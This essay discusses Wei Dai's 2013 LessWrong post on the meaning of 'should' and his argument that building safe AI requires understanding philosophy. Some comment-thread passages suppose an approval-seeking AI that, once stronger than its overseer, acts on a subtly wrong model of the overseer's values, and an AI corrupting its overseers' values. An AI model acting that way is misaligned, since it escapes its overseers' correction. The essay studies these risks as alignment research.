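# Wei Dai's "Normativity and Meta-Philosophy" and the case that AI design needs metaphilosophy

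## What the 2013 post says about the word "should"

*Normativity and Meta-Philosophy* is a short essay by Wei Dai on what people mean by the word "should". He posted it on 23 April 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion forum for rationality, philosophy and artificial intelligence. Dai is a computer engineer who wrote the cryptography library Crypto++ and in 1998 proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin. LessWrong readers know him better for his work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent ought to choose. The essay does not mention AI. Dai argues in other posts, some earlier and some later, that the builders of AI need to understand philosophical reasoning.

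The essay belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. An ethicist might ask whether it is wrong to lie to a dying friend, while a metaethicist asks what "wrong" means in that question and what kind of fact, if any, could settle it. People also use "should" outside morality, as when a doctor tells a patient that he should finish the antibiotics, or a statistician tells a colleague that she should use a larger sample. Philosophers use "normativity" for whatever "should", "ought" and similar words have in common across morality, rational choice and belief. In the comments on an earlier post, *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), Dai defined morality as the part of normativity that concerns values, as opposed to rationality. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how people do it and why it ever succeeds. Dai brings it up only near the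 end of the essay, when he tries to name his own standard for "should".

One of his examples comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It also puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expects the player to take only that box, but leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to take both. The player then takes either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

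If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxers average 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory still recommends two-boxing, because it counts only what an action causes, and the choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, two-boxing yields p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000 less, whatever p is. Both camps want money and can do the arithmetic, but they disagree about what a player *should* do. This makes the problem an unusually clear case of a normative dispute that doesn't come from a difference in values.

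### Yudkowsky's fixed computation

Dai wrote the essay because he found Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation of "should" unsatisfactory. Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, developed it in a long series of posts in 2008. *The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008) identifies "should" with an enormous computation that human brains carry out. The computation checks whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other things. It also includes the moral arguments that would change the speaker's mind if she heard them. Nobody can write this computation down. Yudkowsky called it a "1-place function" because it takes only a situation as input and returns a verdict, without looking up what a particular person wants. He therefore argued that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing people would still not be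 right.

The philosopher Toby Ord summarized this view as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), which compares two calculators. One computes 2 + 3, while the other computes whatever it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so any number it displays is correct. Yudkowsky argues that someone who wonders what is right resembles the first calculator, and that Ord's summary describes the second.

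The pebblesorters, whom Yudkowsky invented for *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), are creatures with a different computation. They care only about building "correct" heaps of pebbles. They cannot say what makes a heap correct, though the reader can work out that the number of pebbles must be prime. A great leader once built a heap of 91, which later generations scattered (91 is 7 × 13). Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, until a philosopher ended it by putting a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, two numbers whose product is 1,957. Yudkowsky meant the parable as a warning to anyone who expects a clever enough machine to find human morality by itself, but it also bears on the word "should". If "should" names the human computation, a pebblesorter who objects to a heap of 1,957 is talking about something other than what anyone should do, and she needs another word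 for it. People on LessWrong wrote that word "pebblesorter::should", after the programming languages in which a prefix and a double colon mark which library a name comes from.

Dai had already criticized this theory in a June 2011 thread under *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*. He took Yudkowsky to mean that a moral question is about one's "extrapolated volition", or what one would want after learning more and thinking longer. Dai objected that this confuses a way of finding an answer with the meaning of the question. One could estimate the trillionth digit of pi by asking what people would conclude after enough thought, but "the trillionth digit of pi" would still not mean "what people would conclude". The argument is good, but Yudkowsky had made nearly the same one against Ord three years earlier. Still, the 2008 posts give Dai's reading some support, since Yudkowsky included in the computation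 every argument that would sway the speaker.

Dai's second objection is stronger. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky restated his view by saying that moral claims get their truth from a logical function, roughly as claims about numbers do. Dai replied about two weeks later in *Morality Isn't Logical* that a valid proof settles a matter for good, provided the logic is consistent, whereas another argument can reverse a moral argument. A person who hears the same moral arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, may reach different conclusions. For all anyone knows, Dai wrote, a person reasoning about fairness may be taking a random walk. If so, the "fixed" computation has no single output, and it is unclear what "should" refers to. Yudkowsky had allowed for this possibility in 2008, when he wrote of the ideal morality he would reach "to whatever extent such an extrapolation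 is coherent", which leaves open how coherent it is.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, an outside critic, responded to the exchange in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013). He mostly sided with Yudkowsky but denied that morality could consist entirely of logic, because logic needs axioms and, for morality, human biology supplies them. He was harder on Dai. He argued that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning as well as proof, and that disputes over moral arguments show little, since people also dispute evolution and climate change. The first point is fair, but the second misses Dai's complaint that there is no accepted method for checking a moral argument. Biologists have methods for checking claims about evolution, even if some people ignore the results.

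### The definition

Dai begins the 2013 essay with three sentences that he considers sensible, given the right speaker and audience. The first is "You should stop building piles of X pebbles because X = Y*Z", which is how one might translate a pebblesorter who has just found the factors of X. Dai argues that a translator has to use some word there, and that few people besides Yudkowsky would object to "should". The second is "We should kill that police informer and dump his body in the river", presumably said by a gangster to other gangsters, who would have no trouble understanding him. The third is "You should one-box in Newcomb's problem", which has nothing to do with morality, human or otherwise.

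A commenter named bentarm raised the possibility that English uses one word for all three only by accident. Another, Viliam_Bur, answered that Slovak and Esperanto also use a single word. This is weak evidence against an accident, since it covers only two languages and one of them, Esperanto, was invented.

Dai proposes that a speaker who says "should" usually means that something is "better according to some shared, motivating standard or procedure of evaluation". The standard has to be *shared* between the speaker and the people she is addressing, though not with humanity at large, which is why the gangster's sentence works in the back room but not in court. It also has to be *motivating*, so that someone who accepts that an option is better by that standard feels some motivation to choose it. Instead of a standard, the speaker may have in mind a *procedure of evaluation*, which is a method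 for judging one option better than another.

That last alternative matters most for the third sentence. Pebblesorters have something close to a fixed standard, even if they cannot state it, but one-boxers and two-boxers have no common standard, since they are arguing about the formula for rational choice itself. They do share a way of arguing. They test a formula on odd cases, look for inconsistencies, and sometimes change their minds. On Dai's definition, that is enough for them to mean the same thing when they use "should" with each other.

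He adds a second, rarer use, in which a speaker says "should" to instil a standard in someone who does not have it yet and is open to acquiring it. In his example, a parent who tells a three-year-old that she should share her toys is probably not appealing to a standard of fairness that the child already holds.

Dai says disagreements about "should" can arise in two ways. People may share a standard but differ over whether something is better by it, or they may have different standards or procedures. Yudkowsky had given a similar list in *By Which It May Be Judged*, where three people find a pie and quarrel over how to divide it fairly. They might reason badly from the same idea of fairness, have wrong beliefs about the pie, or attach different ideas to the word "fair", in which case they are not disagreeing about one thing. The first two cases fall under Dai's disagreement with a shared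 standard, and the third is his difference of standards. Yudkowsky expected human beings with intact brains to overlap a great deal, and expected different standards mainly in psychopaths, aliens and machines, but Dai thinks ordinary people also differ in this way.

Dai's example is a religious extremist whose parents and teachers taught him a rigid code from a holy book, and who will not listen to any philosophical argument against it. In most areas, Dai himself evaluates things by what he calls "doing philosophy". The extremist does not, so the two can exchange "should" sentences without engaging each other. Dai in effect applies Yudkowsky's distinction between humans and pebblesorters to different groups of humans.

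He then admits that the theory is not fully satisfactory, because he does not know what philosophy is and is not even sure that it "really is a thing". When Dai says that someone should do something, he means that it is better according to a procedure he uses but cannot describe. He still claims three modest advantages for the account: it helps explain how "should" in morality relates to "should" in decision theory, it does not assume that all humans ultimately share one morality, and it makes "pebblesorter::should" unnecessary. One reader asked him to summarize the metaphilosophy in a sentence or so, but Dai did not reply.

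### Objections from the comment thread

The essay drew 56 comments, and Dai answered two of the objections in them. In the most highly rated comment, a user called cousin_it proposed treating "should" as plain description, so that "someone should do A" means that A raises the value of a utility function U, which scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. A perfectly consistent agent who believed that A raised her own U would do A. Real people are less consistent, so words can influence what they do, and cousin_it suggested that the further people are from being consistent maximizers, the murkier "should" becomes.

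Dai answered with a sentence that this translation gets wrong. There is no agreed way to write "A raises U" in mathematics; if there were, decision theory would be solved. A theorist can therefore sensibly say, "We should express 'A raises U' as formula X." Under cousin_it's translation, the theorist is instead claiming that expressing it as X raises U. That is a different claim, and it relies on the notion whose formal meaning is in question. Another commenter, Pentashagon, tried to save the translation by arguing that a formula affects utility only through the actions it selects, so one can pick the formula that selects the best actions. This doesn't defeat Dai's counterexample, because it needs some prior way to score the actions, and people disagree about how to do that. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers credit one-boxing with the million dollars that nearly always accompanies it, and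 two-boxers do not.

JoshuaZ went further. Because "should" seems to have so many meanings, he wondered whether people ought to "taboo" it, which on LessWrong means to stop using a disputed word and describe what one means instead. Dai called tabooing risky. Suppose a decision theorist replaces "should" with the formula of causal decision theory. "You should one-box" then becomes the false claim that one-boxing scores highest by that formula, which leaves nothing to discuss. But the discussion was useful because it led to newer theories such as Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which recommends one-boxing. Anyone who had defined "should" by the old formula could not have stated the suspicion that the formula was wrong.

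This is close to the philosopher G. E. Moore's "open question" argument from 1903, which holds that for any description of an action, one can still sensibly ask whether the action is good. Yudkowsky's answer to Moore was that the question only seems open because people cannot recognise their own vast moral computation when it is written out. That answer does not help with causal decision theory, whose formula fits on one line, because people can read the formula and still wonder whether they should follow it.

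A commenter called TheOtherDave was not satisfied. He replied that if he cannot explain what he means by a word, he has no confidence that he means anything coherent by it, and continuing to use it does not help him communicate. He caught himself about to write "So, what should I do instead?" and rewrote it as a question about what would happen if he did something else. He then noticed that in rewording it he had assumed that only consequences matter, which he had perhaps not assumed in the original. An anonymous commenter countered with an example of two builders, Bob and Jill. Bob asks for the hammer that has a black handle, and Jill passes it to him and says "here you are", though Bob could not define "has" and Jill could not define "are". The two commenters eventually agreed that failure to define a word is evidence of not understanding it, but still disagreed about how strong that evidence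 is for everyday words. Dai needs only the narrower point that a bad replacement can be worse than none, and TheOtherDave's rewritten question is a fair example of that.

The most damaging objection to the definition's wording came from an anonymous commenter, and Dai didn't answer it. If "should" means better by some *shared* standard, then it ought to sound odd when someone says that the country should adopt enriched uranium as its money and adds that nobody else shares his standards. It doesn't, because people understand the speaker even if they think he is a crank. CoffeeStain defended the definition by suggesting that the speaker must share *some* more basic standard with his listeners and think uranium money would serve it. The critic replied that "This is our custom, but no one does it that way" sounds wrong at once because being shared is part of what "custom" means, while "You should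 do it, though you wouldn't accept any standard that recommends it" does not sound wrong in that way.

CoffeeStain's defence also makes "shared" too broad. Any two people share some standard if one looks for a basic enough one, so the word would hardly exclude anything, and even Dai's extremist would share a standard with him. The second use of "should" doesn't fit the case either, since it requires a listener who is open to acquiring the standard. It seems safer to treat "shared" as describing what a speaker usually hopes for, because a "should" that appeals to nobody's standard is unlikely to persuade anybody. Dai did write "usually", but a remark about when a word tends to succeed is weaker than an account of what it means, and the same critic complained that Dai had conflated a theory of normativity with an analysis of a word.

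The last objection is that "should" asserts nothing at all. It arose after a user called Shmi proposed filling in the missing clauses in "should" sentences: you should one-box *if you value money*, we should kill the informer *because that is what we do to traitors*. Eugine_Nier had offered a harder example, "One should update on evidence according to Bayes's rule" (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence), which he said sounds unconditional. TheOtherDave then asked why the one-boxing sentence should come with "if you value money" instead of an instruction to value money. He thought that "You should X" is mostly a call to action, much like "X!", and that looking for a proposition in it is like asking what "it" refers to in "it is raining". Shmi replied that Dai's definition allows for both uses of "should", to report that something is better by a standard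 and to influence the listener. Elsewhere in the thread, Viliam_Bur suggested that the essence of "should" is social pressure, and Richard_Kennaway answered that a sentence can exert pressure only through what it means to the people who hear it.

Philosophers have a sharper test for such views, which Peter Geach made famous in the 1960s. Someone can say "If you should one-box, then causal decision theory is wrong" without calling on anyone to one-box. Replacing "you should one-box" with the command "one-box!" turns the sentence into gibberish. So the call to action cannot be the whole meaning of "should", though it may well be part of it, and Dai uses "motivating" to capture that part.

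### Realist, relativist or expressivist?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Relativists hold that the truth of moral claims depends on a standard that can vary between people or groups. Expressivists hold that moral sentences mainly express attitudes or urge them on others. Dai's main definition is relativist in form, because it makes "better" depend on the standard that speaker and audience share, and his remark about children adds a small expressivist element. Yudkowsky's theory is harder to label. In *By Which It May Be Judged* he denied that it was anti-realist. He also rejected several philosophers' comparison with words that rigidly pick out the same thing in every possible world. He said he cared about the thing itself, whatever sound people attach to it.

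Dai's relativism may be limited, however. If people who do philosophy well enough and long enough tend to reach the same answers, "better according to philosophy" could be nearly as objective as a realist would like, at least for those who accept the procedure. If their answers instead depend on which arguments they met first, his "should" will mean different things for him and for another philosopher. The 2013 essay cannot settle whether philosophers would converge, since that depends on what philosophy is.

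## From the meaning of "should" to the design of AI

Dai had a practical reason to ask what philosophy is. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), three years before the essay on "should", he argued that the builders of a "Friendly AI" must either solve most open problems in philosophy or work out how people do philosophy and program a machine to do it, and that they would have only decades. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's name for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. Dai thought understanding philosophy looked slightly easier than solving all its problems, or at least that fewer people had tried it.

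He never connected this claim to the 2013 essay step by step, but a reader can reconstruct the argument from several posts:

1. People answer normative questions by some standard or procedure of evaluation. This is from the April 2013 essay.
2. For people who reflect on such questions, that procedure is mostly philosophy. In April 2013 Dai said this only about himself, so the general version goes beyond his text.
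3. Nobody can yet say what philosophy is. Dai admitted in April that he couldn't, and three months later, in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (July 2013), he saw no visible progress by anyone else.
4. A very powerful AI will face normative questions that its builders have not settled. The July 2013 post supplies this premise.
5. The builders must therefore answer every question in advance, have the AI borrow the minds of human philosophers, or understand philosophy well enough to write it down as a program. This conclusion is also from July 2013.

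The conclusion also assumes that a clever enough AI will not take up philosophy by itself. Dai conceded in July 2013 that it might, but he saw no way to be confident of this beforehand. His reason for doubt was an example from 2010.

### A maximizer that cannot doubt its prior

An expected utility maximizer picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value under a fixed utility function. It needs a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. Dai considered a maximizer with a "universal" prior, which covers every world a computer program could generate and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. A world whose shortest program is L bits long gets a weight of roughly 2^−L. If L is 100, that is about one in 10^30, but evidence can raise the world's probability. Each observation that is twice as likely in that world as in the alternatives doubles its odds,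 so a hundred of them make the odds roughly even.

A world that no program can generate has a weight of zero. Bayes's rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E), so if P(H) is zero, the new probability is zero whatever E is.

One commenter recalled a test case that Dai had used against this prior. Suppose the maximizer finds a box that seems to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. A person who had checked thousands of the box's answers might suspect that physics is not computable. The maximizer would always prefer another explanation, such as that someone had stored the answers to these questions in the box, because every finite list of answers can be produced by some program. More computing power would only let it calculate its probabilities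 more precisely. It would also have no reason to adopt a prior that allows for uncomputable worlds, since it would judge the new prior by the old one.

Dai also thought that Bayesian updating is a mistake in some situations. Commenters discussed "counterfactual mugging", in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After she updates on seeing tails, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing, so a standard expected-value maximizer refuses.

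Several readers asked in what sense the maximizer is wrong. One argued that if it loses money by betting on an uncomputable sequence, making money may not be its goal. Another answered that it loses because it predicts the sequence badly, which is an error whatever its goal. A third asked whether Dai had anything besides intuition to support his view, since the universe may well be computable. That is a fair question, but in a computable universe the maximizer would be right by luck, because it would have been just as certain in an uncomputable one.

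The example shows that a mind can be extremely capable and still unable to examine its own assumptions. It applies less to the AI people actually build, because no physical machine can calculate the universal prior exactly.

### Why people can do philosophy

If such minds are possible, it is puzzling that human minds are different. Dai pointed out that people once had no concept of probability, but they went on to develop expected value, Bayesian updating and the universal prior, and later came to doubt the last two. He could not see how this philosophical ability would have helped foragers or early farmers, and evolution cannot select for an ability because it will be useful later. He offered three possible explanations but did not know how to choose between them. Philosophical ability may be nearly universal among possible minds, with maximizers as a rare exception. It may be a side effect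 of selection for something else. Or it may be rare, and humans were lucky to get it.

What an AI builder has to do depends on why humans can do philosophy. If nearly all minds can do it, her AI will have the ability without extra work. If humans have it by luck, she will probably have to build it in herself. If it is a side effect of something else, she needs to know what that is.

Most commenters who offered an explanation thought it was a side effect. One wrote a parody about the unreasonable effectiveness of astronomy, asking why evolution gave humans the ability to see stars, and another replied that eyes good enough to spot predators in the dark can see stars too. Others suggested that people evolved to tell stories, to win political arguments, or to manipulate each other and resist manipulation. These guesses are plausible but not very reassuring, because an ability that evolved for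 winning arguments may not reliably find the truth.

Some readers denied that philosophy has been effective at all, since philosophers agree on so little. Dai replied that their agreement on Bayesian updating and expected utility is "near total". A commenter who had discussed these ideas with professional philosophers guessed that 80% of them had not heard of either.

### Three designs

In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, Dai listed the areas of philosophy an AI would need if it took charge of the universe. It would need moral philosophy to determine which futures are valuable, and moral philosophy depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. It would also need decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, or it might make bad decisions "for eternity". Dai named three ways of dealing with this and said a real design might mix them.

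The builders of a **Normative AI** solve all the philosophical problems themselves and code in the solutions. Philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries without settling them. The builders would also have to foresee every problem that could arise before the end of the universe. Dai worried about the problems nobody has thought of, beyond the few he could name, such as how an agent should reason when it can copy itself, or what happens to its values when its picture of the world changes radically.

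A **Black-Box Metaphilosophical AI** uses the minds of human philosophers to answer philosophical questions, though its builders do not understand how philosophy works. Dai objected that it is hard to test or debug something one does not understand. He had in mind a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which the AI seemed to need superhuman power before it could get any answers from the philosophers. The builders would have no safe way to test such an AI, and it is unclear why it would behave well before it had those answers.

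A **White-Box Metaphilosophical AI** runs an explicit algorithm for doing philosophy, written by people who understand what philosophy is. Dai called this perhaps the most promising approach, mainly because so few people had attempted it that nobody could say it was superhumanly difficult. In the comments he added that its builders could start with little computing power, check the quality of its philosophy, and fix bugs before adding more power. But he had no clear idea how to begin.

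Dai concluded that people probably cannot solve these problems with high confidence until they are much smarter than they are now. He therefore wanted to enhance human intelligence first, for example through embryo selection or cloning. He argued that enhancement is ordinary science and engineering, and that a failed attempt does not end the world. He thought work on Friendly AI was counterproductive because it brings powerful AI closer and leaves less time for enhancement. By Dai's account, Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought the problems were not that hard relative to his own abilities. AI has since advanced far faster than human enhancement, so Dai's preferred order now looks unlikely without a long pause in AI development.

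### Defences of the black box

Vladimir Nesov, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, thought that Dai had made the black box sound more mysterious than it is. He argued that an AI can protect a goal before it knows what the goal is. Nesov suggested defining the AI's goal by a program that contains emulations (running computer copies) of the brains of a team of researchers. The AI would guard against dangers while the researchers worked on moral philosophy for as long as they liked. Its builders would need a sound decision theory, a powerful optimizer and the emulations, but they would not have to solve ethics.

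Dai answered that the AI would need superhuman power to get enough computing resources to run the emulations, so nobody could safely check beforehand that the box gave sane answers. Nesov replied that humans would develop the emulations and test them in the usual way. They could test the AI separately by checking that it correctly evaluates simpler boxes they fully understand. Dai then realized that he had misread the proposal as having the AI develop the emulations itself.

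He still worried about timing, because someone had persuaded him that cruder brain-inspired AI would arrive before faithful emulations, and that a Friendly AI that waited for emulations would therefore come too late. Nesov agreed that waiting was risky, but he saw no realistic plan without emulations. Nesov's answer on testing seems to me to work only in theory, because it depends on emulations, which the leading AI systems of 2026 did not need.

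Another commenter defended designs in which the AI learns to give answers a human overseer would approve of, and denied that such an AI has to be superhuman. He asked Dai to imagine being the AI, with a superintelligent alien as the overseer. He argued that Dai could serve the alien fairly well without sharing its philosophy, by gathering resources, avoiding anything it would find terrible and leaving it in control. Dai agreed, as long as he remained weaker than the alien. If the alien upgraded him past its own level, he might come to trust a subtly wrong model of its values and act on it. His good behaviour before the upgrade would have given little warning of this.

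The commenter expected a slightly weaker AI to notice such a flaw before a stronger one could act on it. He also asked why Dai feared black boxes more than a Normative AI, which has to work in circumstances nobody foresaw. Dai had no specific flaw to point to, but he expected failures with that much computing power to be catastrophic, and he distrusted theoretical arguments that they wouldn't be. This is a good reason to be careful with any of the three designs, but it gives little support for ranking the black box below the others.

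They also disagreed about how much caution would reduce productivity, which matters if careful projects have to compete with careless ones. The commenter guessed about 1%. Dai thought that explaining an improvement to an overseer could easily take more work than inventing it. The commenter proposed spot checks. If the overseer demanded an explanation in one case in 10,000, and each explanation took 100 times as much effort as the work itself, explanations would add an average of 100 / 10,000 = 1% to the effort. Dai replied that the AI would still have to predict the overseer's judgement in all the other cases.

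The white box also had critics. One commenter cited the philosopher Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Philosophers looked for a way around this conclusion because they found it unacceptable, not because it broke a rule of inference. If philosophy depends on values in this way, the commenter argued, nobody can write an algorithm for it without first describing human values, and the white box becomes a mixture of the other two designs. The objection is strong against a pure white box. It does not rule out an AI that takes human intuitions as data and weighs them by an explicit method, though someone would still have to find that method.

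### Does the AI need to get everything right?

Dai set a very high standard for success in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*. He wanted an AI that minimizes "astronomical waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the value lost when the universe's resources go unused. Dai distinguished this from "AI safety", which he took to mean making sure a particular AI doesn't cause a disaster.

A commenter who leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, rejected the goal. Dai answered that preventing astronomical suffering raises the same philosophical questions, and that he had meant any large shortfall from the best possible outcome. The user cousin_it would have been happy with an AI that improves life on Earth and leaves people the option of colonizing space later. Dai asked how such an AI would stop people from running private simulations of hell,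 or from using up the resources of space in a race to claim them. cousin_it replied that humans would be doing these things, so the AI only needs power over humans.

This exchange weakens the premise considerably. An AI with the modest goal still has to know which simulations contain suffering, which is a hard question about consciousness, but it does not need a complete theory of value before it starts. Dai was not fully committed to the larger goal. He said he gives each moral view he finds plausible a share of his time, and that the part of him that cares about "unbounded utility" had written the post.

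### The 2019 version

*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) restates the three approaches and adds two that other people had suggested, which made Dai slightly more optimistic. One is the Long Reflection, in which humanity stops technological progress before colonizing space and spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy. The other relies on "corrigible" AI, which accepts correction from its users. If enough users care about philosophy, their AIs could protect them and obtain a share of the universe for them while they work out the answers. Dai thought competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses made it hard to reach any of the five outcomes without something going wrong.

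Shmi called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that when people work on a problem for years and every approach looks hard, that is evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi accepted this, and cited quantum gravity as a case where early failures were a sign of decades of little progress to come. But he pointed out that quantum electrodynamics makes extremely precise predictions although nobody has made its mathematics fully consistent, and he suspected that AI alignment could succeed in the same untidy way. William_S asked whether a "pretty good" future really needs so much philosophy. Dai allowed a significant chance that it doesn't, but would not rely on luck. William_S eventually accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, though not as proof that humanity is doomed without it.

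The most sustained objections came from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field. He was most optimistic about corrigible AI with overseers who care about philosophy. Dai objected that AI could corrupt the overseers' values, either by accident or because somebody wants it to. Even asking an overseer a question might change her values. Shah answered that deliberate corruption is largely a problem of incentives and policy, and that careful overseers could tell the AI to watch for accidental corruption. He also asked why the overseers and the AI could not solve metaphilosophy together.

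Dai answered that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so human-level AI probably won't help much if people have made little progress by then. Shah found this ambiguous. If Dai meant that AI can't help because metaphilosophy is very hard, that is no argument for working on it now. If he meant that people's neglect of the problem would itself keep AI from helping, he needed to explain why, and Shah saw no reason to believe it.

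Dai also argued that AI may speed up technology more than philosophy. Experiments can correct an AI's engineering mistakes, but philosophy has no comparable check, and companies will pay more for technical ability. Shah had expected AI to have roughly human strengths and weaknesses, and thought the large supply of philosophical writing might even favour philosophy. He eventually called the lack of a check a strong argument for Dai's position and removed his statement of optimism from the newsletter, though he remained optimistic. The dispute is still open, and Fin Moorhouse discussed it with Dai in an interview for Forethought, a research organisation.

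### If there are no normative facts

The design argument depends very little on Dai's definition of "should". He reached its main conclusion in 2010, before he published the definition. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's fixed computation also still needs a way to find out what the computation returns. But the definition does raise a further problem, because if people use different procedures of evaluation, an AI that does philosophy serves those who accept philosophy as their procedure. Dai's religious extremist does not accept it, and he could reasonably complain that the builders had decided the matter against him.

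The nature of normative facts matters more. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014), Dai described six views that he found plausible. The last column below shows what each would mean for an AI that does philosophy well.

| Dai's label | What is true | What the AI could find |
|---|---|---|
| Realist and internalist | There are facts about what everyone should value, and most advanced civilizations discover them and come to share similar preferences | Values that hold for everyone |
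| Realist and externalist | Such facts exist and motivate part of most minds, but other parts pull elsewhere | The same values, which people only partly follow |
| Relativist | There are only facts about how to turn emotions, drives and inconsistent wishes into consistent preferences | The right way to work out each person's values |
| Subjectivist | There are no such facts, but each person's reflection settles on one result | What each person would settle on |
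| Moral anti-realist | Reflection can end in different places, though facts about rationality remain | Several end points, none of them more correct |
| Normative anti-realist | There are no normative facts at all, even about rationality | No correct answers to normative questions |

Dai placed Yudkowsky's view nearest to the relativist or subjectivist position. A commenter objected that none of the six positions can be tested, which is true, but builders who ignore the question will still build in an answer. On the realist views, an AI that reasons well might find the right values whichever philosophers it learned from. On the subjectivist view, it matters whose minds go into the black box. If moral anti-realism is true, the order in which those people hear the arguments also matters, and whether they drank coffee beforehand might too, to use Dai's example. This uncertainty is a particular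 problem for Normative AI, because its builders would have to commit to one of these views in advance.

Normative anti-realism weakens the argument most. If it is true, no decision theory or prior is the correct one, so builders could not fail to find it, and the maximizer's prior would not be objectively wrong, though Dai had supposed in 2010 that it was. Builders would still have to give the AI some way of choosing, and different ways could lead to futures that they would love or hate. That is enough reason to study how people reason about such questions, but it gives builders no reason to defer to philosophy if they would rather write in what they want.

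## What philosophy is, and whether it can be written down

Building a White-Box Metaphilosophical AI requires a description of philosophy precise enough for a machine to follow. Dai made his fullest attempt in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He wanted people to understand "doing philosophy" at least as well as they now understand doing mathematics or science. He did not expect this to happen before powerful AI arrives, but he thought that a small chance was worth pursuing and that a failed attempt would at least be evidence that the problem is hard.

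### Confusing questions and endless debate

Dai starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions, which they have no established method for answering. Accountants have a method for working out whether a company made a profit, but nobody has one for working out whether insects matter morally.

Dai connects this to "distributional shift", the machine-learning term for a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is later given. A model trained on daylight photographs may confidently mislabel night photographs. People sometimes notice that a case is unlike anything they know and feel confused instead of answering at once. Dai thinks philosophical reasoning may then let them extend what they know in a principled way.

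One commenter thought a Bayesian agent could do the same. Suppose a coin lands heads 1,000 times and the agent becomes almost sure it always will. A single tail refutes that hypothesis and spreads the agent's belief over several others, which the commenter compared to feeling confused. This covers cases where the right hypothesis was already on the agent's list. It does not help the maximizer that gives uncomputable worlds a probability of zero. Philosophical confusion often resembles that case, because nobody has yet thought of the right answer.

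Dai suspects that philosophy can solve any kind of problem, but so slowly that people have done best by using it to find faster methods. They used it to work out how to do science, and then let scientists answer the scientific questions. Another commenter objected that philosophers are good at asking questions and at separating out those that other fields can answer, but terrible at answering questions themselves. Someone else replied that philosophers propose answers all the time and merely fail to convince each other.

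Dai also describes philosophy as an interminable debate. A mathematician can settle a dispute with a proof that others can check step by step, but a philosopher needs an argument that survives every counterargument, including those nobody has thought of. Each reply can meet a further objection, and Dai suggests that any fixed number of rounds may be too few for some philosophical problems. He later said that a 2018 proposal to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge had probably influenced him here.

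This leads Dai to a comparison with a "General Turing Machine", an idea from computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writes its answer and stops. A General Turing Machine can keep revising its answer, and it solves a problem if it makes only finitely many revisions and ends up with the right one.

Such a machine can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary program can solve in every case. It first writes "runs forever" and then runs the program it was given. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "stops". It makes at most one correction and always ends up right, but an observer who sees "runs forever" may never learn whether that answer is final.

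Philosophers have been in the observer's position. By one commenter's count, they took knowledge to be justified true belief for 2,300 years, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a similar case, a woman glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and justified, but she does not seem to *know* the time. The comparison with the machine holds in this respect, but it also assumes that philosophers would eventually stop revising and be right, which nobody has shown.

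### A model with three parts

Dai then divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- A: proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments
- B: evaluating the ones that already exist
- C: updating a hidden state, which changes how the person does A and B from then on

Dai gives no worked example, but the history of Newcomb's problem fits the model well. Nozick's 1969 paper set out an argument for each choice (A). Many philosophers found the argument for two-boxing more convincing (B), but they then had to explain what was wrong with treating a choice as evidence about the prediction.

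Medical examples helped philosophers develop causal decision theory. Suppose a gene causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Someone who treats her choices as evidence would give up smoking because smokers are more likely to have the gene, even though quitting cannot change her genes. Most people think that would be silly. By about 1980, several philosophers had worked out versions of the theory. They had also got into the habit of asking whether an act causes an outcome or merely indicates it (C), and that habit influenced which theories they thought of next and which arguments impressed them.

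Many people on LessWrong were programmers, and they thought of the player as a program that the predictor could run in advance. They naturally asked what the program should output wherever it runs, which led to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Dai's "updateless" theory. On this view, it matters less that the predictor has already filled the boxes. The two groups knew many of the same arguments but weighed them differently.

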